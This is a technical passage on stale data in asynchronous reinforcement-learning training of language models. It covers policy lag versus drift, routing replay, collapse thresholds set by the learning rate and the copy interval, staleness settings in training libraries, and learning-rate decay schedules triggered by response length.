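Data becomes stale when one batch feeds several updates or when generation and training run at the same time. If a trainer splits a batch into N mini-batches and uses each once, they are on average (N − 1)/2 updates old when used. Each further pass over the batch uses the data N updates later than the pass before.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the delay in asynchronous training into generation time and waiting time. Suppose the inference engine starts a response with version 100 of the weights and finishes it with version 103, and the trainer uses it at version 105. The first token is five updates old and the last is two. Three of the first token's five updates of delay came from generation, and the other two came from waiting in the queue, which is the only part a shorter queue would reduce.

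When a response is sampled from several versions of the policy, no single π_old generated all of it, so the engine mismatch measured from recomputed probabilities also includes some staleness. The fixed-weight measurement recommended earlier avoids this problem.

A sample's age is an imperfect measure of its staleness, because ten small updates may change the model less than two large ones. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes policy lag, the number of updates since sampling, from policy drift, the distance between the token distributions of the sampling and update policies. Most software limits lag instead of the drift that the KL measures.

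### Two, four and eight updates per batch

Zheng and colleagues tested several updates per batch on their model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Every update used 1,024 responses, so generating 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 responses at a time gave two, four or eight updates per batch. They kept the precision settings and the capped importance ratio from their on-policy runs. Clipping was based on the ratio of π_θ to π_old, with limits of 0.8 and 1.27.

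With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early and reached lower peak scores if the team left out either clipping or routing replay. Routing replay had brought no benefit in on-policy training, but it became necessary once the weights changed between sampling and updating.

The better form of replay depended on the number of updates per batch. R2, which reuses the trainer's earlier choice of experts, did better with two updates. R3, which reuses the sampler's choice, did better with four and eight, and R2 could not keep training stable when staleness was high.

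Zheng and colleagues suggest that this reflects how much each method changes the policy being trained. R2 adds no bias in the first mini-batch, which is half of the data when there are two updates per batch but only an eighth when there are eight. With more updates, the closer agreement from R3 may outweigh its bias. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the large mismatch from 8-bit sampling may have favored R3.

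Once training was stable, the on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores. Larger batches sped up training because more processors could generate responses in parallel.

*PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with different training data. Its method adds a small predictor to each router so that the recorded experts are those the router is likely to select after the next few updates. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four math benchmarks.

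| Method | 2 updates | 4 updates | 8 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.7 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| GSPO | 35.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with R2 | 37.6 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| GRPO with PR² | 46.8 | 46.2 | 41.9 |

Every method did worse with eight updates than with two, as expected if stale data hurts training. Predicting the router's movement may not fully explain PR²'s nine-point gain over R2 with two updates, when no response is more than one update old. By the end of training, the recorded experts fully matched the router's current choice in 88.8% of cases with R2 and 91.5% with PR². That difference is small for such a large gain, so the predictor may also help in some other way.

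### How old asynchronous data can be

Studies from 2026 give very different limits on how stale data can be, partly because they measure different things. *DORA* (2026) describes an asynchronous system that allows responses to be up to three versions old. In its logs of 365,120 responses, 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one version old. *DORA* attributes the gap to selection, because longer responses to harder problems are more likely to finish after a weight update. The model's accuracy was improving by only 0.113 percentage points per step, so a delay of three versions should lower accuracy by about 0.34 points.

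This is good evidence that slightly older models write equally good responses. We can't infer much from it about whether training on those responses is stable, because stability depends on the probability ratios. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found that allowing older data slowed early learning.

The most systematic evidence on collapse comes from Song, Xu and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026). They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on math problems, varying the learning rate and how many updates they made before copying new weights to the sampler. They added no correction for staleness beyond GRPO's clip. The table gives the update at which reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

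| Updates between copies | Rate 1e-6 | Rate 5e-7 | Rate 2e-7 | Rate 1e-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was 1.6e-6 or less, and they collapsed when it was 3.2e-6 or more. An engineer who doubles the interval should therefore expect to halve the learning rate. This product is the sum of the learning rates over the updates between two copies, so limiting it limits how far the weights can move before they are next copied to the sampler.

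Among the runs that collapsed, the learning rate alone determined when. The number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was always 3.2e-5. This product is less exact than it looks, because the researchers dated each collapse to the next saved checkpoint. With 32 updates between checkpoints, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have begun at any earlier update. Most settings also had only one seed.

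A lower learning rate can delay a collapse without preventing it. With 16 updates between copies, reducing the rate from 5e-7 to 2e-7 moved the collapse from update 64 to update 160. At 1e-7, the run stayed stable until it ended. To check whether stability was just a longer delay, Song and colleagues trained the larger Llama model for about 1,400 updates with 32 updates between copies. It did not collapse at any of the four rates they tested between 5e-8 and 8e-8.

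Qwen3-8B, trained on other math problems with 16 updates between copies, lasted twice as long before collapsing at each learning rate that led to collapse. A team therefore has to measure these limits for its own model and data.

Much older data is usable if the trainer adapts its step size. The method of Huang and colleagues multiplies the learning rate by

√( effective share of this batch / effective share when on-policy )

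If the effective share is 90% when the data is on-policy and then falls to 10%, the learning rate falls to a third. The trainer computes the share from uncapped ratios. The method also uses a new baseline that reduces gradient variance. With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B trained stably on data up to 128 updates old.

Training on data this old was no faster than training on data 10 updates old. At 10 updates, the model reached 71.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in 92.8 processor-hours, compared with 72.0% in 134.4 processor-hours for synchronous training. On a longer tool-use task, using data two updates old reduced training from 420 to 169 processor-hours, with slightly higher accuracy. There is little reason to use extremely stale data, even when a method still works with it.

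### How training libraries limit age

In its March 2026 survey, Hugging Face found that libraries handle stale data by rejecting samples above a certain age, limiting how far generation runs ahead, or reweighting old samples in the loss. Many libraries combine these methods.

| Library | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo RL | `max_trajectory_age_steps` | Drops samples above the age limit |
| PipelineRL | `max_lag` | Drops samples above the age limit |
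| TorchForge | `max_policy_age` | Drops samples above the age limit |
| SkyRL | `max_staleness_steps` | Holds back new generation at the limit |
| open-instruct | `async_steps` | Limits how far generation runs ahead; 1 by default, 8 in production |
| AReaL | `max_head_offpolicyness` | Limits how far generation runs ahead; optional weights have a cap of 5 |
| PRIME-RL | `max_async_level`, `max_off_policy_steps` | Limits the version gap and cancels old generations |

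Dropping old samples wastes the compute used to generate them and can bias the data. If long responses are the oldest, as in the *DORA* logs, a strict age limit removes mostly long answers to hard problems. Delaying new generation avoids this bias but leaves processors idle.

All these settings count updates, so how much movement they allow depends on the learning rate. A limit of eight updates allows up to ten times as much movement at a learning rate of 1e-6 as at 1e-7. If the updates point in the same direction, the KL from staleness can be 100 times as large.

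An age limit also treats every token in a response alike. According to *Stale but Stable* (2026), most tokens in asynchronous data have probabilities close to those under the sampling policy, but a small fraction drift far away. If all tokens share one clip, a clip tight enough to control those few tokens slows learning on the rest. The paper's method therefore adjusts the clip using each token's log-ratio. That ratio also includes engine mismatch, so the clip may tighten on tokens that are not stale.

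### A learning rate that follows response length

Zhang and colleagues lower the learning rate during the run, so that early training stays fast. Their schedule starts from the sudden jump in response length that they saw about 200 steps before collapse. It has three steps:

1. Keep the initial learning rate and note the step at which the average length surges.
2. Multiply that step number by about 1.8 to get the decay period.
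3. Halve the learning rate at the end of each period until it reaches 10% of its initial value.

For a surge at step 100 and an initial rate of 1e-6, the decay period is 180 steps.

| Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1–180 | 1e-6 |
| 181–360 | 5e-7 |
| 361–540 | 2.5e-7 |
| 541–720 | 1.25e-7 |
| 721 onward | 1e-7 |

A fourth halving would lower the learning rate to 6.25e-8, which is below the floor, so the rate stops at the floor instead. The rate doesn't change when response length surges, because the harm from longer responses seems to build up slowly.

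They tried three decay periods on each of two models, with one update per batch and therefore no staleness.

| Model | Surge | Decay period | Period ÷ surge step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 125 | 1.1 | Stable |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 204 | 1.9 | Stable, slightly better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 250 | 2.3 | Collapsed later than with a constant rate |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 100 | 1.1 | Little loss of performance |
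| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 160 | 1.8 | Best |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 204 | 2.3 | AIME 2024 accuracy declined |

On both models, the schedule raised peak validation accuracy and kept the gap between the engines small. Masking tokens with large ratios out of the loss did not prevent collapse on the 4B model by itself, but it did when combined with the schedule. Capping token ratios at 2 prevented collapse without the schedule, and adding the schedule improved accuracy further.

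The factor of 1.8 was fitted to two related models trained on the same data, so it may not carry over to others. The table supports a looser rule, since the first halving worked at 1.1 to 1.9 times the surge step and came too late at 2.3 times. Starting early did little harm, so a shorter period is the safer choice when an engineer is unsure. The rule also needs a clear surge, which a model that already writes long answers may never show. Its training would then continue at the full learning rate.

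### Whether a KL trigger would act in time

A schedule triggered by the KL itself would work even without a length surge, but in the 4B run it would probably have started the decay too late. The gap between the engines rose sharply only around step 300, as accuracy collapsed. Starting the decay at step 204 prevented the collapse and starting at step 250 did not, so the decay had to start at least 50 steps before the sharp rise.

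This comparison is not a direct test. The run with a period of 250 only halved its learning rate at step 250 and kept that rate until step 500. Cutting the rate straight to 1e-7 might have prevented the collapse, and a more sensitive alarm, such as one set at twice the baseline KL, might have gone off before the rise was obvious on a plot, but Zhang and colleagues tested neither.

With stale data, other signals can change before the KL does. In the run by Huang and colleagues with data 10 updates old, the effective sample size fell before the KL spiked, so a learning rate tied to the effective sample size would have started to drop sooner than one tied to the KL. Song and colleagues tracked how closely each gradient's direction matched that of the previous gradient. Near the stability limit, this measure looked normal until just before the collapse, which makes it a poor trigger.

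An asynchronous run also responds slowly to any trigger. If the queue holds eight updates' worth of responses when the trigger fires, the trainer must either discard them or keep learning from data that the old weights produced. Lowering the learning rate immediately slows further drift, but the queued responses are still stale.

Early stopping within a batch depends less on advance warning, because the KL between π_old and π_θ directly measures how far the updates have moved the policy. But this KL can't detect engine mismatch, which was the only gap between the sampling and update policies in the 4B run.

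It is better to lower the learning rate too early, which slows a run somewhat, than too late, which can ruin it. This is a reason to use response length or effective sample size to trigger the decay and keep a KL alarm as a backstop. If the alarm goes off, cutting the rate to its minimum at once is probably safer than halving it, although no published experiment has compared the two.
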